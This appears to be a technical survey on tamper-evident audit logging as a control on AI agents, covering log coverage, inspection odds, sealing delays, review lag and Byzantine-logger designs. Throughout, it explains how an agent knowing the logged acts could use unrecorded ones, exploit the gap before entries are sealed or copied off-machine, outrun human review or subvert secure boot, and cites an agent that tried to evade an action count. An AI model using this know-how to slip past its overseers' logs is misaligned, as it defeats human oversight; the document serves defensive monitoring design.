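The first five rows are information security standards. The academic rules left the fewest exploits completely unrecorded, but on average they recorded less than a sixth of an exploit's calls, which may be too little to reconstruct an attack. The exploits were demonstrations and weren't designed to avoid the audit system.

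Gandhi and colleagues compared lists and did not run the exploits, so an attack that left no trace under these rules might still have shown up elsewhere, such as in a network log. An agent with administrator rights also does not need to attack the kernel. The percentages are therefore not estimates of how much of an agent's work a log would miss.

Operators keep the lists short mainly because logging slows the machine. When Gandhi and colleagues set the standard Linux audit system to log every system call, the overhead reached 261% for memcached, a program that keeps frequently used data in memory. One minute of that test produced 2.2 GiB of logs. Their system, OmniLog, logs every call with an average slowdown of 3.2% on one type of processor and 3.6% on another, so speed is no longer a strong argument for a short list.

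In a later study, *Attack Effect Model based Malicious Behavior Detection*, Wang, Bu and colleagues (2025) used a different measure. They used a language model to extract 85 things worth monitoring from reports of real attacks, such as deleted files and changed firewall rules. The standard Linux audit system could monitor 49% of them, and Auditbeat, the best existing tool they tested, could monitor 75%. Their own combination of tools reached 84%, leaving 14 uncovered. They also point out that some security-relevant changes happen inside a running program without any system call, so even a log of every call would miss them.

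These figures count what a tool can monitor, while the 2023 figures count what common settings record during an attack, so the two aren't comparable. Wang and colleagues also assume that the machine is uncompromised at the start and that the attacker comes from outside the company.

Car makers have a similar problem. *From ECU to VSOC* (2025) examined 53 attacks on cars' diagnostic functions and found that the industry's standard logging could fully record 20 of them and partly record another 10.

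### What knowing the coverage does to inspection

Suppose a log records a share c of the acts open to an agent, and an inspector reads a random share p of the entries. An actor who doesn't know the coverage picks forbidden acts at random. Each act is recorded with probability c, and the inspector reads the entry with probability p, so the actor is caught with probability pc and escapes with probability 1 − pc. If the acts are independent, the probability of being caught at least once in k acts is

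1 − (1 − pc)^k.

This assumes that the inspector recognises every forbidden act in the entries they read. If they recognise only a share d of them, pc becomes pcd. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses a similar formula for company audits. An auditor who checks 8 of 20 controls and spots 80% of the faults in them has a 32% chance of finding a given fault in one audit and a 69% chance over three audits.

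An actor that knows which acts the log covers can restrict itself to unrecorded acts. For those acts c is 0, so the probability of being caught is 0 for any p and k.

| Recorded (c) | Inspected (p) | Unaware, 10 acts | Unaware, 50 acts | Aware, 10 acts | Aware, 50 acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 10% | 14% | 53% | 0% | 0% |
| 50% | 10% | 40% | 92% | 0% | 0% |
| 90% | 10% | 61% | 99% | 0% | 0% |
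| 90% | 100% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 0% | 0% |
| 100% | 10% | 65% | 99.5% | 65% | 99.5% |

An operator who tests the inspection by planting random violations sees only the "unaware" columns. In the fourth row, the test would make inspection look nearly perfect.

The aware columns are based on the assumption that an unrecorded act can always achieve what the actor wants, which is often false. Let G be the set of acts that would achieve a given harmful result, such as getting a customer file out of the company. If even one act in G goes unrecorded, the aware actor can use it and never be caught. If the log records all of G, the probability of catching the actor is 1 − (1 − p)^k, even if the log misses most other things the agent does. Raising c from 50% to 90% does not help against this actor if one of the acts still unrecorded can get the file out.

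The actor may also be wrong about what the log covers. If the log records a share q of the acts that the actor believes are unrecorded, and the inspector reads a share p of entries, the actor's probability of being caught over k acts is 1 − (1 − pq)^k. With q at 5% and p at 10%, that probability is 22% over 50 acts. For an unaware actor, it is 92% when the log records half of all acts.

An agent that knows how a check works may still be unable to exploit it. Theodoro told an agent how an auditor would count its actions and asked it to make the count come out too low. The agent stopped using scripts in 11 of 23 work sessions, compared with one session under neutral instructions, and never found another way to avoid the count. The estimate had trouble with scripts whose log lines disappeared together, so avoiding scripts probably made the agent easier to count. Theodoro calls this a weak adversary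 because it had only one session, could not see inside the counting method and didn't know where the gap was. A model that had the full rules of Dai and colleagues' comparison did find a gap, by copying text from elsewhere in the run.

### Secret and random inspection

An operator can reveal how it chooses log entries to inspect and still keep the choices unpredictable. Blocki, Christin and colleagues (2013) model this in *Audit Games*, with the example of a hospital checking whether employees looked at patient records without good reason. The auditor announces the probability of inspecting each target and the fine for violations. The employee sees both and then picks the most rewarding violation. Blocki and colleagues have the auditor move first partly because they think an audit method, like a cryptographic algorithm, should work even when everyone knows it.

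Take a simple case in which an undetected violation is worth 1 to the employee, and a detected one is worth nothing and costs a fine of x. The employee's expected gain is

(1 − p) · 1 − p · x,

which is zero or less once p is at least 1/(1 + x). With a fine of 1, inspecting half the cases is enough to make a violation unprofitable. The random draw works like a key, since it is secret beforehand and the auditor makes a new one each time.

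But the hospital can only draw from accesses that its system recorded. An unrecorded access has p = 0, so the employee gains 1 however large the fine is. In the model, outsiders such as journalists can also discover violations that the auditor missed, but they may not discover an AI agent's unrecorded acts. It is unclear what would count as a fine for an agent.

A limit on the number of inspections also creates a problem if the agent can tell when none are left. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) studies an inspector who must spread a fixed number of inspections over a longer period, and an inspected party that can count them. If the inspector commits to the best random schedule, the inspected party behaves legally as long as inspections remain. An operator with a fixed monthly quota should therefore keep the agent from learning when the quota has run out, or use a separate random draw each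 time to decide whether to inspect.

The recording itself can also be random. Suppose a separate machine switches on full recording for one hour in ten, chosen at random, and somebody reads everything it captures. An agent that commits one otherwise unrecorded act in each of 20 different hours would then have about an 88% chance of being caught (1 − 0.9^20).

This works only if the agent can't tell when full recording is on. A slowdown as large as the one in the memcached test would reveal that it is on, and some models write during tests that they are being tested. With an overhead of 3% or 4%, the operator may as well leave full recording on all the time.

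### Recording effects

There are many ways to send a file out of a company, but in every case the file ends up outside it. An operator who records that effect doesn't have to foresee every command that could produce it, and so can cover all of G without listing its members. A gateway that all outgoing traffic must pass through can record this effect for emails and uploads.

The final state of the system, which Theodoro used to estimate missing actions, is another record of effects, but it can be very incomplete. About 40% of the actions left no trace in it in the sessions recorded for the live test, which deliberately included corrections and reversals. The final state is also of little use for detecting acts that change nothing, such as reading a confidential file.

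An operator needs a list of expected events, drawn up independently of the log, to measure how well the log covers the effects that matter. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (2026) defines coverage as the number of expected events with at least one validated observation, divided by the number expected, and warns that the figure is meaningless without such a list. If a firm's workflow called for 200 approvals in March and the log contains 188 of them, coverage is 94%. An agent that knows the list can still take actions that nobody thought to include.

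### Keeping the settings from the agent

The easiest precaution is to deny the agent access to the logging settings and to the log itself. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) reports that NIST's cybersecurity centre wants logging that agent systems can't tamper with. Blocking changes to the settings matters more than blocking reads, because an agent that can edit the settings can create a gap in the log, while an agent that can only read them has to find an existing one. Few agents need to read the settings, so reads can usually be blocked too.

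Keeping coverage secret takes little effort, and as the example with q = 5% shows, an agent that has to guess takes some risk. But coverage is a poor secret to rely on by Petitcolas's standard. Administrators and auditors all need to know it, an agent can partly infer it from its own work, and after a leak the operator can't replace it as easily as a key. Many firms also take their audit rules from published standards. Gandhi and colleagues could measure the gaps in those rules only because the rules are public, and their threat model already assumes an attacker who knows about the audit system.

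An operator should therefore choose what to log as if the agent knew the list. Keeping the list secret would also make the log harder to use as evidence, because an auditor can't draw conclusions from a missing entry without knowing what the log was set up to record. The logger can write a hash of its settings as the first entry, add a new one after every change, and anchor each hash outside the machine. If an auditor later finds no uploads in the log for a certain night, they can check a copy of the settings against the hash to see whether the logger was set to record uploads at the time.

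## Acting faster than entries are sealed and people review

Suppose the overnight agent copies a customer file at 01:14, and the log covers this kind of event. The logger seals the entry a moment later, a copy of the entry reaches an outside server later still, and the auditor reads it in the morning. A fast agent can exploit each delay in a different way.

Let v_j be the time of event j and r_j the time somebody acts on its log entry. As before, s_j is the time of sealing, and a_j is the time a copy or an anchor reaches an outside party.

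| Interval | Length | What someone in control of the machine can do | Does the classical model cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event to seal | s_j − v_j | Remove or change the entry without a trace | No, it treats the two as simultaneous |
| Seal to outside copy or anchor | a_j − s_j | Without the old keys, destroy the entry but leave signs of tampering. With them, rewrite it undetected | Yes, if the attacker arrives after the seal |
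| Outside copy to human response | r_j − a_j | Continue acting | No |

The exposure window is the time between an event and the moment its record can no longer be changed undetected. For an intruder who arrives later, the window closes when the logger seals the record, but an agent that has had the keys since the first entry can change the record undetected until it is copied or anchored outside the system. If a logger seals records within a microsecond but sends copies out once an hour, the window is at most a microsecond for the intruder and up to an hour for the agent.

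Suppose the agent takes 20 actions a second. An agent that waits for a model's reply before every action would be slower, but one that runs scripts, or a team of agents on one machine, could reach this rate. If each entry becomes safe after 0.1 seconds, two actions are exposed at any time. If the logger sends entries off in batches every 30 seconds, up to 600 are exposed just before a batch leaves, and 300 on average. Agent Flight Recorder, which anchors its log after every 100 events, would do so every five seconds. If a person reviews the log four hours later, the agent will have taken 288,000 actions by then.

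### Key changes and fast break-ins

Bellare and Yee advised operators to update keys more often where "fast, automated break-ins" were likely, and reported updates every 100 milliseconds. Each stage between updates has a single key, so a longer stage leaves more entries for an attacker to rewrite. For the agent in the example, a 100-millisecond stage contains two entries and a 15-minute stage contains 18,000.

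Operators still use long stages. Dörre and Ottenhues illustrate journald's sealing with a 15-minute interval. If an attacker breaks in at 08:35, the keys for entries from 08:01 to 08:16 no longer exist, but an entry from 08:32 is unprotected because its stage runs until 08:45. They write that protecting events just before a compromise is outside journald's scope. In return, each key belongs to a fixed period of clock time, so an administrator can verify one part of the log without starting from the first entry. Ghaf's *Forward Secure Sealing* describes another system that seals audit logs at a regular interval the operator can set.

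Changing keys more often shortens the period a stolen key covers, but it can't protect an entry that has not yet reached the program that seals it.

### The delay before the seal

On Linux, the kernel carries out a program's request, writes a message about it and puts the message in a queue in memory. A separate logging program later collects, seals and stores the message. Paccagnella, Liao and colleagues (2020), in *Logging to the Danger Zone*, pointed out that all earlier designs had assumed an event enters the secured log the moment it happens. They measured a delay of 25 to 250 milliseconds.

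An attacker who gains full control during the delay can remove the message before it is sealed. The sealing program never receives it, so the finished log has no wrong tag or gap and passes verification. Paccagnella and colleagues demonstrated this on a real audit system. Hoang, Wu and Yuan write in *Faster Yet Safer* that the attack broke every secure logging system then available for Linux.

The earlier security proofs are still correct, but they were wrongly applied to machines that queue messages before tagging them. In the forgery game, the challenger tags each message as soon as the adversary submits it, so the game has no state in which an event has happened but its message is still in a queue.

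The delay also varies with the machine's workload. In *Sealing the Window*, Mishra and Sekar measured how long three common audit systems took to get entries into storage. On a busy machine, two of them, auditd and sysdig, took one to ten seconds because entries arrived faster than the programs could process them. A newer system, eAudit, took about a tenth of a second.

On a quiet machine, eAudit's delay rose to an average of nearly ten seconds, and sometimes approached 100 seconds, because eAudit kept a separate buffer for each processor core and an idle core didn't empty its own. An agent working at night on an otherwise quiet server would have benefited from this fault even if it didn't know about it.

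Mishra and Sekar timed attacks that give an ordinary user full control of a Linux machine, in order to judge how short a delay has to be. Of 15 recent vulnerabilities with a working attack, the fastest three let the attacker take over and stop the logger within 8 to 15 milliseconds. All three audit systems were much slower.

These attacks are prewritten programs, which run equally fast whether a person or an AI agent starts them. So an agent's own speed matters little before entries are sealed, but much more when people have to review what it did.

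### Sealing inside the kernel

Paccagnella and colleagues built KennyLoggings to remove the delay before sealing. It seals each entry inside the kernel before putting it in the queue and changes the key after every entry. They call this guarantee synchronous integrity, meaning that tampering with an event's record is detectable from the moment the event occurs. An attacker can still take an entry out of the queue, but anyone who later checks the tags will find that it is missing. Paccagnella and colleagues suggest that the administrator have the system sign a known message just before each audit, to expose a log that an attacker has cut short.

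KennyLoggings adds about 340 nanoseconds per entry for sealing, and programs that generate many log entries ran 8% to 11% slower in tests. To save time, it computes 200,000 keys in advance, which leaves 3.2 megabytes of secrets in memory that an attacker could try to observe.

QuickLog2, by Hoang and colleagues, reduces the secret material to 48 bytes. It also seals a 256-byte entry in 205 nanoseconds, compared with 362 for KennyLoggings. Instead of storing a tag with every entry, it keeps a single running tag,

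T_i = T_{i−1} ⊕ MAC_{K_i}(M_i),

where M_i is the i-th entry, K_i is its key and ⊕ combines two strings bit by bit (exclusive or). An attacker who wants to drop the last entry has to take its tag back out of T, but the logger has already erased the key needed to compute that tag.

The formula is safe only with a new key for each entry. If entries a and b shared a key K, MAC_K(a) ⊕ MAC_K(b) would be the same in either order, and an attacker could swap them undetected. With separate keys, swapping the entries changes both tags. QuickLog2's auditor can compute many of the tags at the same time, whereas Ma and Tsudik's running tag hashes each step into the next, so an auditor must work through the log in order.

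Hoang and colleagues also found that Bellare and Yee's security proof doesn't apply to KennyLoggings, contrary to what Paccagnella and colleagues had claimed. The proof requires separate secrets for sealing an entry and deriving the next key, but KennyLoggings used the same secret for both. They say a different proof is possible with a stronger assumption about the hash function.

When Mishra and Sekar ran both systems on a single core with a heavy workload, programs slowed down by an average factor of six to ten. On eight cores the overhead reached about 3,000%, because the cores had to take turns sealing. Mishra and Sekar could reproduce the originally reported overhead of around 10% only at the lighter loads used in the original papers. Both systems also require a modified kernel, and each exists for only one old version of Linux.

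### Nitro and its security game

*Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* presents Nitro, a system that runs on a standard kernel and gives each processor core its own key and running tag, so the cores don't have to wait for one another. Nitro's overhead was 10 to 25 times lower than that of competing systems in stress tests, and 2 to 10 times lower with everyday programs.

The stress tests also measured how many entries each system lost to overload when there was no attack. The middle column shows the results for eAudit after Nitro's designers added their sealing method without redesigning the rest of the system.

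| Workload | QuickLog2 | eAudit with seals added | Nitro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated mail server | 93.9% | 35.7% | 0.4% |
| File search | 98.0% | 48.9% | 1.9% |
| Web server | 95.2% | 34.6% | 0.5% |
| Compiling the Linux kernel | 30.9% | 9.8% | 0.0% |

When overload causes such a loss, the failed check may look like an attack. An agent that starts many processes at once could lose most of its record this way without intending to hide anything.

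Nitro's designers define security through a game for what they call forward authenticity:

1. The adversary chooses the log entries M_1 to M_q.
2. The challenger picks a secret starting key and state, seals the entries in order, and replaces the key and state after each one. It also encrypts a copy of the running tag at every step.
3. The adversary receives the final tag, all the encrypted tags, and the current key and state. This represents the takeover.
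4. The adversary returns its own entries, M′_1 to M′_r, and a tag T′.

The adversary wins if T′ is the tag that the auditor computes for the new log and either r < q or any of the first q entries differ from the originals. The condition r < q makes cutting off the end of the log count as a forgery, whereas Bellare and Yee's game tested only whether the adversary could forge a tag.

The adversary can always win this game against KennyLoggings because it stores its earlier tags unencrypted. The adversary can delete the latest entries and submit the shorter log's tag. Nitro encrypts the tags it stores. The proof shows that the adversary's chance of winning is at most the chance of breaking the underlying functions plus the chance of guessing a tag. For Nitro's 64-bit tags, the chance of guessing one is 2^−64. On the test machine, which has a separate tag for each of 36 cores, that chance is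 at most 36 times larger, or about 2 in 10^18.

The stored tags also help an auditor salvage part of a damaged log. Suppose Nitro stores an encrypted tag after every 100 entries, and an attacker who takes over after entry 1,000 changes entry 950. The stored tags up to entry 900 still match, so the auditor knows the first 900 entries are unchanged. If the system kept only a final tag, the auditor would know that something was wrong but not where.

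To save time, Nitro keeps sealed entries in memory and passes them to the storage program only about once a second. Its designers say this doesn't affect security, because an attacker with full control could alter the disk as easily as the memory. That is true for detecting changes, but an auditor who wants to read the entries needs a copy elsewhere.

### Getting entries off the machine

Mishra and Sekar note that without those entries, an investigator can't tell what the attacker touched and has to assume the whole machine is compromised. Sending each entry to a trusted machine immediately, as Schneier and Kelsey recommended, is hard on a busy server, which can generate hundreds of thousands of entries a second. In *HARDLOG*, Ahmad, Lee and Peinado measured about 90 microseconds to write one small block to a storage device over USB 3.0, which allows only about 12,000 writes a second.

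HardLog therefore treats events that can give code new powers, such as starting a program or changing permissions, as critical. The kernel stores all the entries so far on a separate audit device before it allows a critical event to proceed. Entries for other events, such as reading a file, reach the device within 15 milliseconds. The machine can add entries to the device but can't change or delete them. Programs ran 6.3% slower on average with HardLog.

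HardLog's 15-millisecond delay in protecting log entries may still be too long. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *The HitchHiker’s Guide to High-Assurance System Observability Protection with Efficient Permission Switches*, reproduced a published attack that took control and deleted the log in about 12 milliseconds, so all traces of it could disappear. They add that this doesn't mean the delay is too long for most attacks. HardLog should also retain some of the evidence if an attack includes a critical event.

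HitchHiker changes the hardware permissions on the memory that holds log entries, so that even the operating system can no longer alter them, and only later writes them to disk. This shortens the delay before entries are protected to between 0.1 and 1 millisecond, with an average slowdown of under 6%. At the slowest setting, HitchHiker preserved at least 97% of the entries from the strongest attack its developers tried, and lost only entries from the attack's last step.

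Zhang and colleagues also tested OmniLog's method of protecting each entry immediately. It slowed three server programs by 15% to 53% when the log covered application and network events as well as system calls, so speed can still be an obstacle on servers that log heavily at several levels.

Mishra and Sekar's WinSeal combines immediate sealing with fast delivery to a remote server. Entries usually left the machine within 0.7 to 5 milliseconds, and always within 10. Each entry's sequence number determines its key, so processor cores can seal entries in parallel and an auditor can check later entries even if an earlier one is missing. Total overhead was 9.5% with fast delivery alone and 15% with sealing added. The seals matter most when the network fails, because even an interruption of less than a second lets entries pile up on the machine.

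| System | When tampering becomes detectable | When the entry is out of an attacker's reach | Reported overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| KennyLoggings | At the event | When the operator next exports the log | 8% to 11%, far higher under heavy load |
| HardLog | It prevents tampering instead | Before a critical event, otherwise within 15 ms | 6.3% |
| HitchHiker | It prevents tampering instead | Within 0.1 to 1 ms | Under 6% |
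| WinSeal | At the event | Usually within 5 ms | 15% |

The percentages come from different workloads, so they can't be used to rank the systems. Most of the overhead comes from recording every system call, and a log of an agent's actions is much smaller. At Ahmad and colleagues' 90 microseconds per write, storing 20 actions a second would take about 1.8 milliseconds of each second. An operator can therefore hold each action until its entry is safe outside the machine without slowing the agent much. But one action may start a script that makes thousands of system calls, and recording those would bring back the high overhead.

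### When an agent already has privileges

The systems above all assume that the logger can protect the entries describing a break-in before the attacker gains full control. In Zhang and colleagues' model, the attack starts at t_s, when the attacker has no special rights, and the attacker gains full control at t_c. The entries written between t_s and t_c describe the break-in, so the logger has to protect them before t_c. Zhang and colleagues call entries from after t_c "worthless for forensic analysis". Nitro also assumes that there is enough time to seal an entry quickly before the attacker gains control, but not to send it to a separate program first.

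An agent that already has administrator rights may never need to break in. Suppose it receives those rights at 22:00 and works as intended until 02:10, when a malicious document redirects it. Both t_s and t_c are 02:10, so no entries lie between them, and all the harmful actions come after t_c. The seals protect the entries from the four hours when the agent worked as intended, and possibly the entry showing that it opened the document.

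| The agent's position | When it gains control | Can the logger seal evidence of the attack first? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary account, then a break-in | At the end of the break-in | Yes, if sealing is fast enough |
| Administrator rights, redirected later | When it reads the document | At most the reading of the document |
| Administrator rights and wrong aims from the start | At entry 0 | No |
| Acts only through a gateway on another machine | Never, unless it breaks into the gateway | Yes |

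In the second case, a logger with a short delay can still be useful. After reading the document, the agent can't act on it until the model replies, which often takes a second or more. By then, a logger that delivers entries within milliseconds would have sent the entry showing what the agent read. If the logger sends a batch every 30 seconds, that entry might still be on the machine.

The cautious choice is to count t_c from the moment a hostile agent could control the logger. But the agent still has to act to use that ability, and its first action is also an event that can be logged. If it runs a command to stop the logger, a system like HardLog should store the entry for that command before it runs. The last entry in the outside record would then be the command that stopped the logger, so an auditor would at least know when to stop trusting the machine.

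This works only if the kernel is still uncompromised at that moment. Mishra and Sekar assume that no attacker has administrator rights when logging begins or for a few seconds afterwards. An operator can start the logger before the agent, but an agent that maintains the server may be able to change what starts after the next reboot. Zhang and colleagues rely on secure boot, which checks the system's configuration at startup, to guarantee that the system starts uncompromised. An agent with the right to approve new configurations could defeat that check.

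### When people respond

Once an outside server has an entry, slow review doesn't weaken it as evidence. But the longer review takes, the less anyone can do about what the entry records.

Forensic logging is based on the assumption that a useful response will still be possible after an attack. Dörre and Ottenhues mention closing the hole the attacker used, adding new defences and informing the people affected. Ahmad and colleagues designed HardLog for investigations and periodic checks rather than real-time attack detection, and they describe administrators who collect logs routinely, for example every day. At 20 actions a second, an agent takes about 1.7 million actions between daily checks. The operator may be able to restore files the agent deleted from a backup, but nobody can reliably get back a customer file it sent to a stranger.

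Daily checks are more useful against the intruders Mishra and Sekar describe, who often stay hidden in a network for weeks or months. An administrator who finds them on the third day can prevent most of what they had planned. An agent that needs ten minutes to reach its goal will have taken 12,000 actions and finished long before anyone checks the log.

Such an agent may have no reason to tamper with the log. Mishra and Sekar regard deterrence as the main benefit of tamper detection. Attackers may prefer to leave their traces in place, because people might overlook the traces but a verifier is certain to detect the tampering. The same reasoning applies to an agent whose reviewers are slow, since it can leave a complete and accurate log and still finish acting before anyone reviews it.

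Hiring more reviewers won't solve this. If a person needs five seconds to read an entry, 288,000 entries take 400 hours, and keeping up with the agent would take 100 people reading at once. A program can read the log first and pass on only suspicious entries. But if it flags one entry in a thousand and a person needs a minute to judge each, one reviewer would still fall behind, because the agent's four hours of work would produce 288 flagged entries, which take nearly five hours to review.

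The alternative is to make the agent wait. HardLog delays a critical event until its record is safe, and an operator can hold an irreversible action, such as sending a file outside the company, until a person has approved it. An operator can also limit how many unreviewed actions the agent may accumulate. With a limit of N and a review delay of D, the agent's average rate can't exceed N/D, so a limit of 1,000 and a four-hour delay allow about one action every 14 seconds. That would remove most of the agent's speed advantage, which is a reason to apply such limits only to irreversible actions.

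Either control has to refuse an action when nobody answers. The service Shaw tested runs the call anyway by default. With that setting, an agent could send the file while the reviewer was asleep, and the log would accurately record the transfer but not prevent it.

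## Older models in which a participant is dishonest from the beginning

Most of the logging designs so far assume that a machine starts out honest and an attacker takes it over later. Researchers on distributed systems, where many computers work together over a network, have long studied the harder case of a "Byzantine" participant, which may deviate from the rules in any way and at any time, including in its first message. Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel write in *The Case for Byzantine Fault Detection* that such a participant may corrupt its own data, send random messages, or send messages meant to subvert the system.

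Forward integrity protects entries written while the logger was honest, but a Byzantine logger may never have been honest. Several older designs still provide some guarantees about such a logger because they rely on another party to be honest.

### A logger that nobody trusts

In 2009, Crosby and Wallach published a design that assumes the logger is never trustworthy. They thought this assumption fit the real threats better than forward integrity did, partly because insiders with high-level access may subvert the logging system. Their model has many clients that report events, one untrusted logger that stores them, and several auditors, at least one of whom is incorruptible.

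After each new event, the logger publishes a signed commitment, a short value that depends on every event so far. Auditors can demand two kinds of proof. A membership proof shows that a commitment covers a particular event. An incremental proof shows that a later commitment covers the same events as an earlier one, with any new events added at the end. If an incremental proof links two commitments, and the logger proves membership of an event at position i under each, the two events must be identical. Crosby and Wallach call this historical consistency.

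A hash chain can supply both proofs, but only if the logger sends every hash in between. In a log of 80 million events, that means sending an average of 40 million hashes for a randomly chosen event. Crosby and Wallach's history tree needs about 3,100 bytes.

Suppose a small tree has room for eight events and holds three. Let h_1, h_2 and so on be the hashes of the events, and □ an empty slot. The logger combines neighbouring values in pairs until one value, the root, remains. In slightly simplified form, the root after three events is

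R_3 = H( H(p ‖ H(h_3 ‖ □)) ‖ □ ), with p = H(h_1 ‖ h_2).

After four more events it is

R_7 = H( H(p ‖ H(h_3 ‖ h_4)) ‖ H(s ‖ H(h_7 ‖ □)) ), with s = H(h_5 ‖ h_6).

An auditor who kept R_3 and now receives R_7 asks for an incremental proof. The logger sends the five hashes p, h_3, h_4, s and h_7. The auditor puts them into both formulas and compares the results with the two signed roots. If both match, the first three events haven't changed, because p and h_3 appear in both formulas. If the logger had altered event 2 after signing R_3, R_7 would contain a different p, and no single value of p would produce both roots. Doubling the size of the log adds at most two hashes to such a proof.

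Auditing also has to start earlier than under forward integrity. Under forward integrity, nobody needs to check an entry that the logger has just added, because the check is unnecessary while the logger is honest and useless afterwards. If the logger was never honest, somebody has to check that it added new events to the log. Clients must also pass each commitment to the auditors immediately, or a client could later collude with the logger to roll the log back.

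Crosby and Wallach still trust the clients at the moment of insertion, and they acknowledge that a malicious client could insert garbage. They guarantee that once a client has inserted an event correctly, nobody can hide or change it undetected, even if the client later colludes with the logger.

For an AI agent, then, it matters who the client is. If the agent reports its own actions, the assumption may fail at every entry. If a mail gateway reports the emails, the agent couldn't remove one from the log without risking detection, even if it had run the logger and held the signing key from the start.

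The tree can also prove that search results are complete. Suppose the gateway flags every email with an attachment. The logger copies the flag to every value above a flagged event in the tree, so an auditor can see that the branches missing from an answer contain no flagged events. This prevents the logger from leaving an email out of its answer, but a client can still leave the email out of the log.

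### Comparing two parties' views

A dishonest logger can also keep two logs and show each to different people. The best-known system facing this problem is Certificate Transparency, which Google proposed after a series of frauds involving website certificates. A certificate authority vouches that a public key belongs to a website, and browsers accept certificates from hundreds of these authorities. In 2011 an intruder obtained a valid certificate for google.com from the Dutch authority DigiNotar.

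Certificate Transparency puts certificates into public logs so that website owners can look for ones they never requested. Anyone who submits a certificate receives a signed promise that the log will include it within a set time. Auditors check that the log includes these certificates on time, and monitors read every new entry. *Secure Logging Schemes and Certificate Transparency* (Dowling, Günther and colleagues, 2016) describes a success from September 2015, when Google employees detected unrequested certificates for two of the company's subdomains within three days of issue.

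Laurie, Messeri and Stradling (2021) note in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* that the logs use essentially Crosby and Wallach's tree. A dishonest log operator who wants to help someone impersonate a bank can keep two logs, one with the forged certificate to show to the victim's browser and one without it to show to the bank. Both logs only grow, and every proof in each is valid. Meiklejohn, Kalinnikov and colleagues (2020) call this a split-view attack in *Think Global, Act Local* and point out that it always works if each client communicates only with the server.

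The victim and the bank can expose the attack by comparing signed roots. If both roots are for 1,000 entries and they differ, the operator's signatures on them are evidence against it. If one root is for 1,000 entries and the other for 1,200, the victim and the bank can ask the operator for an incremental proof between the two, which it can't produce.

Laurie and colleagues did not define a method for this comparison and wrote that clients therefore have to treat each log as a trusted third party. Meiklejohn and colleagues reported in 2020 that hardly anyone had deployed such a method. They proposed having independent witnesses sign each root. A witness signs only if the new root is consistent with those it signed before, and a client accepts a root only if enough witnesses have signed it.

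How many signatures are enough depends on how many witnesses might be dishonest. Suppose there are N witnesses, f of them dishonest, and a client requires M signatures. A dishonest witness can sign both versions of a log, but an honest one signs at most one. Two conflicting roots can therefore collect at most N + f signatures between them, and the attack fails if

2M > N + f.

A client that requires signatures from 10 of 15 witnesses is safe as long as no more than four are dishonest. transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* reports that custodians around the world run 15 devices built to act as witnesses. But a single team operates the network, so the witnesses may not be fully independent. They also don't check whether the log's entries are true.

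Dowling and colleagues proved that a malicious log can't present two different lists of entries for the same root, prove membership of an entry that isn't in the list, or pass off a rewritten log as a longer version of the old one. Their proofs rely only on the hash function and hold even if the log was never honest. They also found that Crosby's earlier proofs assumed the logger had computed each root from a real list of entries, which may be false when the adversary supplies the roots. A malicious monitor also can't frame an honest log for omitting an entry, provided nobody can forge the log's signatures.

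No proof can force anyone to submit a certificate to a log, so Certificate Transparency has browsers reject certificates that come without a log's signed promise to include them. This is meant to make an unlogged certificate useless. Sigsum, a newer system that Rudberg (2026) describes in *Named policies for Sigsum*, applies the same rule to digital signatures in general.

An operator could apply the same rule to an agent's emails by having the gateway block any that lack a signed receipt from the log.

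### PeerReview

Certificate Transparency protects the log but doesn't check whether the recorded behaviour was correct. *PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) describes a system that does both for networks of computers, or nodes, that belong to different owners.

In one example from PeerReview, node B has 10 units of storage to lend. A asks for 8 units and B grants them. Before A returns them, C asks for 5 and B grants those too. Neither A nor C sees anything wrong, but B has promised 13 units. PeerReview detects this in five steps.

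1. Every node keeps a hash-chained log of the messages it sends and receives.
2. B attaches a signed statement to each message, giving the number and hash of its latest log entry. The receiver returns a signed acknowledgement with the same information about its own log. B can't later deny the message, and it can't invent one from A without A's signature.
3. A and C forward B's signed statements to B's witnesses, which are other nodes assigned to check B. A witness asks B for the log entries connecting those statements. If B kept one log for A and another for C, it can't produce a single chain that fits both.
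4. If B hands over a single log, the witness starts a reference copy of B's software, feeds it the recorded inputs and compares the outputs. After lending 8 units, the reference copy has 2 left and refuses to grant 5. The difference exposes B.
5. If B doesn't answer, the witness reports it as suspected. Other nodes can refuse to deal with B until it responds.

Every node can fetch the evidence and repeat the check, so it need not take the witness's word for it.

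Haeberlen and colleagues prove two guarantees, completeness and accuracy. Completeness here means detecting faults, not recording every event in a log. If a node breaks the protocol in a way that affects a correct node, every correct node will eventually expose or permanently suspect at least one of the faulty nodes involved. A node that never acknowledges a correct node's message also comes under permanent suspicion. Accuracy means that no correct node ever exposes another correct node or suspects it forever.

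Completeness requires each node to be correct or to have at least one correct witness. If a fraction φ of nodes is faulty and a node has ψ randomly chosen witnesses, the chance that all its witnesses are faulty is roughly φ^ψ. With φ = 10% and five witnesses, that is 1 in 100,000. In a network of 100 such nodes, the chance that at least one node has only faulty witnesses is about 0.1%.

Extra witnesses use more bandwidth and computing time. In a test with an email system, five witnesses per node raised average network traffic from 18 to 80.5 kilobits a second. When file servers each acted as a witness for two others, they fell to about a third of their normal capacity, though they could recover most of it during busy periods by postponing the checks.

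PeerReview can't detect everything a Byzantine node might do. A faulty weather station could report a light breeze as a gale, and replaying its software would reproduce the same report. A user of a shared storage system could offer to contribute no space, which breaks no rule if the software accepts zero. Haeberlen and colleagues compare this to keeping the letter of the law while violating its spirit.

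PeerReview also acts only after a fault has affected a correct node. The PeerReview paper says that accountability alone is not enough where a fault does irreversible harm, such as making a cash machine pay out. Even the ten-second gap between checks in the paper's experiments would give a fast agent time to act.

### Replaying a whole machine

To use PeerReview, programmers have to understand and adapt an application's code. *Accountable Virtual Machines* (Haeberlen, Aditya and colleagues, 2010) avoids this by recording an entire virtual machine, a simulated computer that can run any operating system and its programs.

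Suppose Alice relies on software that runs in a virtual machine on Bob's computer. They agree on a starting copy of the virtual machine, and Bob's computer records its network messages in a tamper-evident log, with signed statements like PeerReview's. It also records anything else that could make a second run differ, such as the exact point in the program where a hardware signal arrived. Alice then starts her own copy, feeds in the recorded inputs and checks whether it produces the same messages.

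Alice doesn't have to trust the recording software. If Bob changes the log, it no longer matches the signed statements she collected. If he leaves the log alone but used altered software that behaved incorrectly towards her, the replay fails whatever else he recorded, because no correct run can produce the messages she received.

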